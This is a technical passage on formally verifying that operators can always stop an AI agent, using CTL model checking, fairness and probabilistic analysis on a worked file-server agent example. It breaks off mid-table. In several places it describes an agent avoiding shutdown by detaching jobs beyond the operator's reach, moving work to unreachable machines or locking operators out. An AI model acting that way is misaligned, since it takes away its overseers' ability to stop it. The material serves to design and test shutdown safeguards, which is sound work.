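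Another option is to learn the model from records of past actions. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) infers the conditions under which each action works from successful and failed attempts. The method keeps track of the two most extreme models that fit the evidence. The pessimistic model allows an action only if every fact common to all the action's past successes is true again. Plans made with it always work, but it misses some workable plans. The optimistic model allows an action unless a past failure rules it out, so it never misses a workable plan, but some of its plans fail. With enough examples the two models converge. These guarantees assume that the learner sees every state in full and that each action has fixed effects and a simple list of conditions.

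Suppose that operators have sent the file-server agent many stop orders, all while it was in Working, and all of them succeeded. Each time, no deletion was running and the operator could reach the job. The pessimistic model allows a move to StopSent only when both conditions hold. The optimistic model requires neither, because no order has failed, so it includes a move from Batch to StopSent that the real system lacks.

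Checking AG EF stopped does not reveal this error. Batch has a real path to a stop through Loss, Working and StopSent, so EF stopped is true there with or without the invented move. The error affects whether a stop can save the files, which E[not loss U stopped] tests. This formula is true in a state if some path from it reaches a stop without passing through Loss. It is true in Batch in the optimistic model, where the operator seems able to interrupt the deletion, but false in the real system, where the only move from Batch leads to Loss.

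A three-valued model would include the move from Batch to StopSent only as a may-move, because the pessimistic model does not have it. The formula's value in Batch is then unknown, because no path of must-moves avoids Loss but a path that uses the may-move does. To test whether the move is real, the engineer can start a deletion on disposable files and press the button. When the order fails, the method searches for a condition that held in every successful attempt but not in this one. The condition it finds is that no deletion was running. Adding this condition to the optimistic model removes the invented move, and the formula becomes false.

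But the optimistic model still contains another invented move, from Detached to StopSent. The model allows it because no deletion is running in Detached and nobody has ever tried to stop a detached job. Detached has no real path to a stop, so this error would make AG EF stopped pass when it should fail. If the engineer includes the move only as a may-move, the result is "unknown", and the next test is to try stopping a detached job.

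The agent itself is a third possible source. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and they give an algorithm for extracting those predictions from its choices. If the true probability of a move is P, the extracted estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

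where n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can achieve in sequence and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.001, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. An extracted model could thus put the probability of a rare move into Detached at zero, and the trap would vanish from it. The theorem also assumes that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. An environment like that has no traps, so if it contains a stopped state at all, it satisfies AG EF stopped automatically. The assumption is standard in this kind of work, but a shutdown check cannot start from it.

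### Stops that the model takes for granted

Some models include a path to a stop only by assumption. Baheri and Wei's agents have a HALT action that hands control to a human and ends the task. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is certain to lead to a safe end state from every state that is not already unsafe, and that unsafe states are permanent.

This is legitimate for their purpose, which is to bound the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task of limited length. They put a filter (a "shield") between the agent and its tools, and the filter needs a safe fallback when it blocks a call. As long as each call finishes before the next one begins, halting means making no more calls, which a filter can ensure. The filter worked well in the sandbox, where seven agents, six of them built on language models, produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. Those episodes tested which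 calls the filter let through, but not whether HALT would work on a company's servers.

With these assumptions in the model, checking AG EF stopped does not test the stop channel, and a broken stop button would not change the result. Let "stopped" label the safe end state. EF stopped is then true in every state that is not unsafe, because HALT leads to the safe end state in one move, and false in every unsafe state, because no move leads out of it. AG EF stopped is therefore equivalent to AG not unsafe, so checking it shows only whether the agent can do harm, which is still worth knowing.

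In the file-server example, Batch would probably count as unsafe by Baheri and Wei's definition, since the agent has already made an irreversible call. Detached would not, so the assumption would add a move from Detached to Stopped and remove the trap. Anyone relying on HALT for shutdown still has to show that it ends the jobs the agent has already started, including those on other machines. They also have to show that the agent cannot bypass the filter and that an operator can trigger HALT as reliably as the filter can.

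The file-server model contains a smaller assumption of the same kind. The only move from StopSent leads to Stopped, so the machinery never fails in the model. An engineer who has only the manual as evidence should treat that move as a may-move until tests support it. Until then, the check cannot return true for AG EF stopped, because every path from a running state to Stopped uses that move.

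## Running the check and reading a failure

A model checker tests AG EF stopped with two searches. The first works backwards from the stopped states to find every state that has a path to one of them. The second works forwards from the start state to find every state the system can reach. The formula holds if the first search found every state that the second did.

### The backward search

The backward search starts with the stopped states themselves. It adds every state that has a move into the set, then every state that has a move into the enlarged set, and so on until a round adds nothing new. For the file-server agent, assuming that tests have confirmed every move in the model, the rounds are:

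| Round | States added | They have a move to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stopped | |
| 1 | StopSent | Stopped |
| 2 | Working | StopSent |
| 3 | Idle, Loss | Working |
| 4 | Batch | Loss |
| 5 | none | |

The number of the round in which a state joins is also the smallest number of moves from that state to a stop. Batch, for example, needs four moves.

The forward search from Idle reaches Working, then Batch, Detached and StopSent, then Loss and Stopped. That is all seven states. The backward search found every state except Detached, so AG EF stopped fails.

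### The fixed-point form

The backward search ends at a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, use fixed points to write the whole requirement as one expression:

νX.(μY. p ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X

When p is "stopped", the part in brackets is the backward search. μ means the smallest set Y that equals p ∨ EX Y, which the checker finds by starting with the empty set and adding states. ν means the largest set X that satisfies its equation, which the checker finds by starting with all states and removing some. A state stays in X only if it has a path to a stopped state and all its moves lead to states in X.

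In the example, the checker first removes Detached, which has no path to a stop. It then removes Working, because Working can move to Detached. Idle and Loss go next, then Batch and Stopped, and finally StopSent. No states are left, so AG EF stopped is false in every state. It is false even in Stopped, because an operator can restart the agent, which could then detach a job.

The inner part doesn't contain X, so the checker computes it only once, and the total time is linear in the size of the model and the length of the formula. By contrast, the usual symbolic method for linear-time formulas nests one fixed point inside another and takes time quadratic in the size of the model.

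A linear-time check can still take a long time, because each extra true-or-false fact can double the number of states. Symbolic model checkers reduce this problem by storing sets of states in a compact data structure instead of listing each state. According to Kupferman and Vardi, such tools can handle systems with 10^120 states or more.

### Components with no exit

For a finite model, an equivalent test is easier to apply by eye to a diagram. It uses strongly connected components, which are groups of states, each as large as possible, in which the system can get from any state to any other. AG EF stopped holds exactly when every reachable component that the system cannot leave contains a stopped state.

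If a component with no exit contains no stopped state, it is a trap. Conversely, suppose every component with no exit contains a stopped state. A system that leaves a component can never return to it, since otherwise the component it left and the one it entered would be the same. A finite model has finitely many components, so every state has a path to a component with no exit, and from there the system can reach a stopped state.

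The file-server model has two components. One contains only the Detached state, and the other contains the remaining six states and has an exit to Detached. Detached is therefore the only component with no exit, and it has no stopped state.

The test does not work for infinite models. An agent that adds a line to its log at every step never returns to an earlier state, so each state is its own component and has an exit. The test would pass even if nobody could ever stop the agent.

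### What a full counterexample contains

One path is enough to prove that a simple invariant fails. For example, the path Idle → Working → Batch → Loss refutes AG not loss because loss holds in its last state.

For AG EF stopped, the corresponding path is Idle → Working → Detached, which proves much less. The agent hasn't stopped in any of these three states. Detached is different because no path leads from it to a stop, and a single path cannot show that. For the same reason, the model checker nuXmv cannot generate a counterexample for some CTL formulas that fail.

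A full counterexample also needs a set of states that contains the last state of the path, contains no stopped state, and has no move leading out. A reviewer can then confirm that the system can't leave the set by checking its moves one by one, without trusting the checker. Here the set contains only Detached, whose only move leads back to itself. The checker always has such a set, because the states that its backward search leaves out have no moves to the states it collects.

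Valmari (2015) used the tool ASSET for the experiments in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*. ASSET prints the path and draws a line at the state from which the goal can no longer be reached. It then continues the path into a loop in which the system makes no progress.

Before changing the system, the engineer should find out whether the trap exists in the system or only in the model. If the agent cannot start a job outside the operator's reach, the move from Working to Detached is a mistake in the model. If an administrator can kill detached jobs from another console, the model is missing a move out of Detached.

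If the trap is real, the company can prevent the agent from entering it or add a path from it to a stop. Taking away the agent's permission to start detached jobs deletes the move from Working to Detached. The agent can then reach only the other six states, all of which have a path to Stopped, so the formula holds. Extending the stop channel to detached jobs adds a move from Detached to StopSent, and then all seven states pass. In a large model, it helps to list every move from a state that can reach a stop to one that can't. If the start state can reach a stop, every route into a trap includes one of these moves.

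### Which tools accept the formula

nuXmv accepts CTL, including operators nested inside each other, so the engineer can enter AG EF stopped directly. The complete input for the file-server model is short:

```
MODULE main
VAR state : {Idle, Working, Batch, Loss, StopSent, Stopped, Detached};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := Idle;
  next(state) := case
    state = Idle     : Working;
    state = Working  : {Idle, Batch, Detached, StopSent};
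    state = Batch    : Loss;
    state = Loss     : {Working, Batch};
    state = StopSent : Stopped;
    state = Stopped  : Idle;
    TRUE             : Detached;
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG EF (state = Stopped)
```

UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, is more restrictive. Its current manual page, *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, lists E<>, E[], A<> and A[], which correspond to EF, EG, AF and AG, and a "leads-to" query equivalent to AG(p → AF q). Each applies to statements about single states, and *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) confirms that UPPAAL does not support nesting. The weaker query E<> stopped is available, but it tests only the start state, so the file-server agent passes it despite the trap.

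A common way to extend UPPAAL is to add an observer, a second automaton that monitors the first. *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (González, Cristiá and Luna, 2024) uses observers to check timing requirements that the query language cannot express. Observers don't help with AG EF, because an observer follows only the path the system takes and cannot detect whether another path was available.

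UPPAAL also has a separate query language for games, which *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* says can test whether chosen players have strategies that guarantee an outcome. Requiring that the operator have a strategy to force a stop whatever the agent does is stronger than requiring that some path lead to a stop.

Lamport's specification language TLA+ is based on linear time. In the newsletter post *Proving What's Possible* (Computer Things, 2026), the formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne describes a partial workaround for checking whether a system can reach a stop. The engineer checks the invariant "never stopped", and if it fails, the counterexample is a path to a stop. If the model has several start states, this shows only that a stop is reachable from at least one of them. Wayne notes that the trick does not work for "always possible".

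Another way is to turn the requirement into an ordinary invariant by numbering the states. Each state gets its round number from the backward search: Stopped is 0, StopSent 1, Working 2, Idle and Loss 3, and Batch 4. The invariant is that every reachable state is either stopped or has a move to a state with a lower number. If it holds, AG EF stopped also holds, since the numbers cannot fall forever. TLA+ can state this invariant because it has an operator that tests whether a given kind of move is currently possible. No number works for Detached, so the check fails until someone repairs the design. For a large model, finding a formula that produces the numbers can be hard. It may be easier to export the state graph from the tool and run the two searches in a short script.

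### Reducing a large model

When several agents work at the same time, the number of states grows quickly because their steps can occur in many orders. Often the order makes no difference, so the checker can save work by exploring only some of the orders.

In the basic strong stubborn set method, the checker chooses a set of actions in each state and explores only those. The set must meet three conditions:

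- It contains an action that is possible now, unless no action is possible.
- If an action in the set could happen after a series of actions outside it, it could also happen before them, with the same final result.
- Actions outside the set never disable an action in the set that is possible now.

The method can explore an unimportant part of the system and then stop, missing errors elsewhere. The usual remedy is to add conditions, which make the reduced model larger. Valmari proves that checking one property doesn't require these extra conditions. He calls a model "AG EF terminating" if it can get from every reachable state to a terminal state, meaning a state with no moves out. The reduced model has this property exactly when the full model does.

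In the file-server model, Stopped is not terminal because the operator can restart the agent. The engineer can add a terminal state, Retired, for an agent that nobody will restart, add a move to it from Stopped, and label Retired "stopped" as well. If Retired is the only terminal state and only Stopped leads to it, then "AG EF terminating" is equivalent to AG EF stopped, and Valmari's theorem applies.

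Valmari tested the method on Peterson's algorithm, which lets several processes take turns using a shared resource. For a correct version with four processes, the reduction cut the number of states from 26,209,918 to 9,318,636 and the time from 184 seconds to 63. This helps, but a fifth process could easily add more states than the reduction removes, since going from three processes to four multiplied the full model's states by about 270.

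### Passes that mean little

A requirement with a condition can pass because the condition never comes true. Let "need" label the states in which people would want to intervene if they knew the facts. If only bulk deletions lead to such states, and the engineer forgets to model them, AG(need → EF stopped) holds because the model contains no need state.

Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, study such empty passes, which specialists call vacuous. To detect this one, the engineer replaces EF stopped with "false" and repeats the check. The new formula, AG(need → false), can hold only if no reachable state is a need state. The engineer can instead check that EF need is true, which also gives a path to inspect. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a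 new hardware design. In the researchers' experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

AG EF stopped has no condition, and it cannot pass in a model without a reachable stopped state. But it passes in a model where the agent starts stopped and never begins work. The engineer should therefore also use EF to confirm that the agent can reach Working, Batch and any other state that matters.

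Even if a model includes all the right states, checking it can miss a fault when the model assumes that people or processes always come back. Valmari's first model of Peterson's algorithm contained a programming error, but ASSET found no error when run with two, three or four processes. In that model, every process that had used the resource requested it again, and each new request freed any process that was stuck. Valmari then let processes quit permanently. With only two processes and 163 states, ASSET now showed that after one had quit, the other could never get the resource. Similarly, if a shutdown model assumes that the operator always returns to answer the agent's prompts, the check may miss a trap that appears when the operator leaves permanently.

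### Two checkers for AI agents

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs checks of this kind on AI agent workflows written in four popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). Developers use these frameworks to connect steps such as language model calls, tool calls and human approvals. The tool automatically extracts the resulting graph and runs six structural checks on it before deployment.

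Two of these checks concern exits. The first tests whether each exit is reachable from the start, which corresponds to EF. The second uses the algorithm for AG EF exit: it searches forwards from the start and backwards from the exits, and passes only if the backward search reaches every node that the forward search reached.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, and it found structural defects in five. Two workflows had dead ends, including one that drafted replies to emails but had no connection to the step that sent them. In a third, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever with no path to the exit. All three violate AG EF exit. The other two defects were a wrongly typed connection and a missing tool declaration. Because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects, the results don't measure how common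 such faults are in practice. The structural checks were fast, taking about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph of 5,000 nodes.

However, an exit here means the workflow ends on its own, not that a human stops it. A workflow that always finishes by itself therefore passes even if nobody can interrupt it. A monitoring agent that runs until someone switches it off fails unless its graph includes the switch. Another of the six checks tests for a human approval step, which 10 of the 18 workflows lacked. Such a step lets a person block one action but not stop the agent at other times. To test for shutdown, a developer would have to add the operator's stop moves to the graph and count only the states they lead to as exits.

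*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan for a single task. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In CaMeL, a language model writes the plan as a restricted Python program. Before the agent uses any tool, CaMeLoT translates this program into a transition system and sends it to nuXmv with a list of CTL formulas. If a formula fails, CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into written feedback, and the language model revises the plan.

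In the first experiment, CaMeLoT could fully express the security side of 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only when the plan runs. On tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the two systems made the same decision in 59 of 75 cases, excluding 22 in which the plan failed to do the task under either system. The second experiment used seven requirements for a security team's work, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that violated them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that blocked an IP address taken from an untrusted source.

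The third experiment comes closest to AG EF. CaMeLoT can derive requirements from the user's request, and one of its ten templates is AG(call_a → EF call_b), which means that after the agent uses tool a, it can still get to tool b. For example, a user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious, so changing the password must remain possible after the agent has looked. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote 20 test cases, each with one correct plan and one that violated the requirement, and CaMeLoT judged all 40 plans correctly. Two of the cases used this template, but none of the 20 concerned shutdown. The transition system represents the plan's steps and contains no moves by an operator.

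Both tools can also make an EF property appear to hold when it does not. Agentproof assumes the agent might take any conditional connection, and CaMeLoT lets every loop end after any number of rounds. The model can therefore contain an escape route that the real system lacks, such as a way out of a loop whose exit condition never comes true. A shutdown check would have to treat such connections as may-moves.

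### Agents with unlimited tools

The two searches are certain to finish only if the model is finite. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that when agents have tools that can run any program for any length of time, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and makes a dangerous request if the program finishes. Predicting the request means predicting whether the program finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that in general.

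The theorem is about dangerous requests, but a similar construction works for shutdown. Suppose an agent runs a program that nobody can interrupt, and the agent stops if the program finishes. Then `AG EF stopped` holds exactly when the program finishes, so no algorithm can decide the formula for all such agents.

The question about dangerous programs becomes decidable if there are limits on the agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools, and if there is a procedure for recognising a dangerous program. In Franco and Gershenson's model, an agent that remembers at most L items, each a number no larger than B, can be in at most (B + 3)^L situations. With L = 10 and B = 97, this limit is 10^20. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve it quickly in all cases.

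These limits apply to methods that have to work for every agent. An engineer needs a proof for only one design and can choose one that makes the proof easy. If an operator can cut off the program at any step, AG EF stopped holds whether or not the program would ever finish. The model can then represent everything the program does as a single state with a move to StopSent. The engineer still has to show that the real system allows this move, which depends on the switch rather than the program.

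## What a pass does and does not establish

After the company removes the file-server agent's permission to start detached jobs, the model has six states and AG EF stopped holds. This result does not establish who has to make the moves on a path to Stopped, whether they will make them, or how long it may take.

### Lamport's objection

Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, doubts that results of this kind tell us anything about a system. His example is a proof that a user can press q on a keyboard and that a q can then appear on the screen. The argument has four steps:

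1. The user can always press the key. The computer has no influence over this, so there is nothing to prove about it.
2. That a q might then appear is too weak to be useful. We want to know that no q appears unless someone types it, and that a q eventually appears if someone does.
3. A proof that a q is possible therefore tells us nothing about the system.
4. But engineers reason about a mathematical model, and the model may be wrong. If the user in the model cannot press the key, the engineer has made a mistake, and a possibility check will find it.

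In a later comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport notes that he could get money out of a cash machine without having an account if a medium-sized meteorite hit it. A customer wants pressing the right buttons to always produce the money.

The first step of the argument fails for a stop channel. Lamport recommends checking that a model allows "events that the system cannot prevent", and pressing a key is such an event. But an agent may be able to prevent a stop order, for example by moving its job to a machine that the operator cannot reach. The property `AG EF stopped` failed in the seven-state model because the agent could move from Working to Detached. If the real agent can make that move, the model is accurate and the fault is in the design.

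Checking the two properties in Lamport's second step would not have revealed that nobody can stop a detached job. For the file-server agent, the properties are that the agent never stops without an order and that every order leads to a stop. Both hold in the seven-state model because Stopped can be reached only from StopSent, and StopSent leads only to Stopped.

A defender of Lamport could argue that the model is at fault because it omits button presses made while a job is detached. Those presses have no effect, so if the model included them, the property that every press leads to a stop would fail. And if the agent could lock the operator out of the console, the engineer could add the requirement that the operator can press the button in every state. Lamport accepts this requirement as an ordinary safety property. Together, the two requirements amount to the stricter pair of formulas recommended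 earlier for stopping on demand, and a system that satisfies the pair doesn't need a separate possibility check. AG EF stopped is useful for systems that can't satisfy the pair, such as an agent whose deletions nobody can interrupt.

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) takes a slightly milder view. Lamport writes that knowing something might be true of a system, without knowing how probable it is, is of "almost" no practical use, but he grants that tools for checking possibility in his own logic might be worth building. He values such checks mainly as a test of a model's accuracy. If a system doesn't control when users send it input, he writes, an accurate model should always allow them to send it. But an AI agent with enough permissions may well control whether its operators' input arrives, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

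His point about probability is harder to answer. AG EF stopped can hold whether the system follows the path to a stop every day or once in a million years.

### Paths that need the agent's cooperation

Like the meteorite, a path that makes an EF formula true can depend on events outside anyone's control. In the six-state model, the shortest path from Batch to a stop is

Batch → Loss → Working → StopSent → Stopped

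The agent makes the first two moves, the operator makes the third, and the machinery makes the fourth. An agent that responds to every loss by starting another deletion never makes the second move, so Batch and Loss form a trap for this agent.

The checker will find the trap if the engineer deletes the move from Loss to Working and runs the two searches again. The backward search now collects only Stopped, StopSent, Working and Idle. The forward search still reaches Batch and Loss, so AG EF stopped fails. An agent could behave like this without being hostile if it were programmed to repeat a deletion whenever the last one produced an error.

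The general model passed even though it covers this agent, because AG EF stopped requires certain paths to exist in the model, and a particular agent may lack them. If an AG claim about single states, such as "no path reaches a harm state", holds in the general model, it also holds for every agent the model covers.

Removing more behaviour can make the formula true again. If the agent also never starts a first deletion, it cannot reach Batch or Loss, and AG EF stopped holds for it. A pass for one version of an agent is therefore poor evidence about the next, whether the next version adds or removes behaviour.

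To get a result for one particular agent, an engineer can put that agent's choices into the model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this for agents that run on a language model. Once a fixed policy determines every choice, the model becomes a Markov chain, a transition system in which every move has a fixed probability.

A better option is to change the design so that the stop doesn't depend on the agent. If the company modifies the deletion tool to accept orders while running, the operator gains a move from Batch to StopSent. In Loss, the agent can still choose between Working and Batch, but the operator can now send an order from either. In Idle, the agent's only move is to Working. Whatever the agent does, it is never more than one move from a state in which the operator can stop it, so AG EF stopped holds for every agent that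 the model covers.

In a larger model, a small change to the backward search tests for this kind of independence. A state where the operator can move joins the set if at least one of the operator's moves leads into the set. Any other state joins only if all its moves do. In the six-state model, this search collects Stopped, StopSent, Working and Idle, but leaves out Batch and Loss. With the operator's new move added, it collects all six. The search assumes that the operator can act before the agent moves on, which depends on time limits.

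Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can directly express that the operator can bring about a stop whatever the agent does, by requiring ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped to hold in every reachable state. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the members of group A have a strategy to enforce whatever follows it.

### What fairness assumptions add

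EF stopped means that a stop is possible, and AF stopped means that it is inevitable. In Idle, EF stopped is true, but AF stopped is false because the agent can alternate between Idle and Working forever while the operator does nothing. Both results are the same with or without the operator's new move.

To prove that something will happen, engineers often exclude such paths with a fairness assumption. The survey by van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, covers many versions, most of which are weak or strong:

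- Under weak fairness, if a move stays possible without interruption from some point on, the system eventually makes it.
- Under strong fairness, if a move is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions, the system eventually makes it.

The operator can send a stop order in Working but not in Idle. On the path that alternates between these states, the order is possible infinitely often but never stays possible. Strong fairness therefore excludes this path, but weak fairness does not.

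In a finite model where the system can always stop, strong fairness towards every move guarantees that it will stop. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove this using each state's distance from the goal, which is its round number in the backward search. In the original six-state model, Batch is four moves from a stop. An endless path through finitely many states visits at least one of them infinitely often. If that state is Batch, the move from Batch to Loss is possible infinitely often, so the system makes it infinitely often and keeps visiting Loss, which is three moves from a stop. By the same argument, the system also keeps visiting Working, StopSent and finally Stopped.

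The converse also holds, provided that "will stop" means stopping again and again. Van Glabbeek and Höfner state it for a goal that the system has to reach only once, and in that case the converse can fail. For example, a system that starts in a stopped state and then moves into a trap has reached the goal, but AG EF stopped is false.

Lamport uses fairness to check possibility with linear-time tools. The engineer adds strong fairness conditions to the model and checks that a stop occurs infinitely often on every fair path. These conditions restrict how a path may continue forever, but they never rule out a finite beginning. The system can therefore continue fairly from any state it reaches, and since every fair path keeps returning to a stop, a stop is always possible. Fairness is only a step in the proof, so the real system does not have to be fair.

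Strong fairness is much harder to defend as a claim about a real agent. In the original six-state model, it implies that an agent which keeps visiting Loss will eventually return to Working, which excludes by assumption an agent that deletes forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give a similar example in which Bob keeps phoning Alice. Because she could answer at any time, every fairness assumption in their main classification implies that she eventually will, even though she may have broken up with him.

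*Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (van Glabbeek, 2019) gives a more technical example, a wireless network in which any connection can appear or disappear at any time. Delivery of a packet always remains possible, so with a strong enough fairness assumption one can prove that the packet will arrive, without assuming that its source and destination are connected. Van Glabbeek thinks such fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default, but he accepts them in exceptional cases, such as a protocol that resends each message until it receives an acknowledgement. Nobody could prove that protocol correct without assuming that the channel sometimes works. A stop channel that keeps resending an order over an unreliable link could rely on the same assumption, but only if the agent can't interfere with the link.

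### Probability one

Defenders of fairness assumptions often justify them with probability. The earlier result about programs that move at random and terminate with probability 1 extends to any label p. In a finite Markov chain, AG EF p holds if and only if, with probability 1, p holds infinitely often.

*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) proves this for finite chains and for certain infinite ones. If AG EF p is false, the chain has a positive probability of reaching a state from which it can never return to p. For finite chains, the other direction follows from the standard lemma that, with probability one, the chain enters a component with no exit and then visits every state in it infinitely often (*The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, 2018). If AG EF p is true, each such component that the chain can reach contains a state where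 p holds, so the chain visits p infinitely often with probability one.

The result can fail in an infinite chain, as Abdulla and colleagues show with the "gambler's ruin" problem. The same mathematics applies to an agent that counts as safely halted only once it has no open jobs. Suppose that at each step the agent opens another job with probability 0.6 and finishes one with probability 0.4. AG EF stopped is true, since the agent might always finish every job before opening another. But if it starts with one open job, the probability that it ever stops is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If it starts with ten, the probability is (0.4/0.6)^10, which is less than 2%.

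Fixed probabilities are also a strong assumption about people. As van Glabbeek points out, the chance of success may always be positive yet shrink so quickly that success is not certain. Imagine an operator who comes to trust the agent, and who sends a stop order with probability 1/4 on its first visit to Working, 1/9 on its second, 1/16 on its third, and so on. The chance that the operator never sends one is

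(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2

A referee of van Glabbeek's paper objected that such a system enters a new state after each choice, so a finite model does not describe it properly. Van Glabbeek replied that a model with free choices leaves out whatever drives them, which could be an adversary with increasingly unfair dice. For a shutdown model, both points imply that if an operator's attention fades, the engineer should either include that in the states or avoid giving the operator a fixed probability.

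Even with fixed probabilities, the wait can be very long. If a stop order follows each visit to Working with probability 0.001, the mean number of visits until an order is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The chance that no order has come after n visits is 0.999^n. This chance is still 37% after 1,000 visits and falls below 1% only after 4,603, which would take more than six months if the agent visited Working once an hour.

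Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, address the same gap for infinite chains. They study chains that, with probability one, reach either a target or a state from which the target is unreachable. That property alone gives no advance bound on how many steps an analysis has to cover. For some classes of chain, they compute a number of steps after which the chance of having reached neither is below a chosen limit. In the simplest classes, this number grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as it does for the operator here, where reducing the chance of no order from 1% to 0.01% doubles the number of visits, to 9,206.

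### The worst case over the agent's policies

A Markov chain needs a probability for every move, including the agent's, and nobody knows those probabilities for next year's agent. A Markov decision process avoids this problem by giving probabilities to some events and leaving others, such as the agent's moves, as free choices. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that each policy for the free choices turns the process into a Markov chain, and that a model checker such as their tool Storm can compute the lowest and highest probability of reaching a state over all policies.

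Suppose in the original six-state model the operator sends an order with probability 0.001 on each visit to Working, and the agent otherwise chooses its next move freely. The highest probability of ever stopping is 1, which an agent achieves by never deleting anything, because it then keeps returning to Working until an order arrives. The lowest is 0.001, which results if the agent starts a deletion on its first visit to Working, unless an order arrives first, and never returns to Working.

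EF stopped is true when the highest probability is above zero, so it describes the most cooperative agent. A probabilistic requirement can cover the least cooperative one. In the usual notation,

P≥0.99 [F stopped]

means that the system eventually stops with probability at least 0.99, whatever policy the agent follows. The six-state model satisfies AG EF stopped but fails this requirement by a wide margin. If the operator can also send an order from Batch, again with probability 0.001 on each visit, the lowest probability rises to 1. Every agent then has to pass through Working or Batch at least once every two moves until an order arrives, so the operator keeps getting new chances.

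Unlike AG EF stopped, a worst-case result still holds when the agent loses some of its behaviour. An agent with fewer choices has fewer policies, so the lowest probability across them cannot decrease. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to check controllers written by language models. These controllers are lists of rules that may allow several actions in the same state. If a requirement is met even under the worst choices among the allowed actions, every controller that keeps to those actions also meets it, including one that uses memory or chooses at random.

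Arya and colleagues tested the approach partly on grid worlds in which an agent must visit three goals while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. The rule lists met all the requirements on about 90% of held-out maps, compared with at most 77% for the alternative methods. Checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new controller for each map. A company could use this method for shutdown by fixing which actions its agent may take and checking the worst case once. The result would hold for a replacement agent under the same restrictions, as long as the model of the agent's surroundings and operators remained accurate.

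Small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the result substantially. Volk and colleagues analyse a children's board game in which players try to collect fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If each face may instead have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the best achievable probability of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, depending on whether the die favours the players. Storm accepts such ranges and can compute the result for the least favourable values. An engineer who knows only roughly how often operators intervene can therefore enter a range.

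Using an operator's usual behaviour can also mislead because operators rarely stop an agent that is working well, so a low probability of an order may show only that they are satisfied. To test whether they could stop it, the engineer can model an operator who has decided to do so and sends an order at the first opportunity. This operator must succeed with probability at least 0.99 from every reachable state, against every policy of the agent. In the original six-state model, the lowest probability of success is 1 from Idle and Working but 0 from Batch and Loss. With the operator's new move, it is 1 from all six states, until the engineer adds the chance that the stop channel fails.

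## Adding a deadline, so that the stop comes before the harm

In the six-state file-server model, `AG EF stopped` holds even though an operator who wants to interrupt a bulk deletion has to wait until the files are gone. A late stop still prevents the next deletion, but most people who ask for a stop button want one that works before the damage is done.

### Order before clocks

The until operator can require the stop to come first, without any measure of time:

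AG(not loss → E[not loss U stopped])

From every reachable state except Loss itself, some path must get to a stop without passing through Loss.

The checker searches backward from Stopped as usual, but never adds Loss. It adds StopSent, Working and Idle, and then the search ends because Batch can move only to Loss. The formula therefore fails at Batch, where the files still exist but nobody can save them. Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues call such a state a point of no return in *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (2021). Their example is a surveillance drone that is still flying normally but has gone too far to return safely to base.

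If the company adds the move from Batch to StopSent, the search collects Batch as well, and the formula holds.

AG EF stopped has to stay in the specification, because the new formula places no requirement on the Loss state. If the agent could never leave Loss, the new formula would still hold, and nobody could stop the agent after its first deletion. The new formula also covers only the next loss, since the model doesn't record past deletions.

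### Adding seconds

Suppose the company now measures how long each move takes:

- the operator's press, from Working or Batch to StopSent: 10 seconds
- the halt, from StopSent to Stopped: 30 seconds
- the deletion, from Batch to Loss: 25 seconds
- every other move: 5 seconds

The fastest stop from a state is the path to Stopped with the smallest total.

| State | Fastest stop in the original model | Fastest stop with the move from Batch to StopSent |
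|---|---|---|
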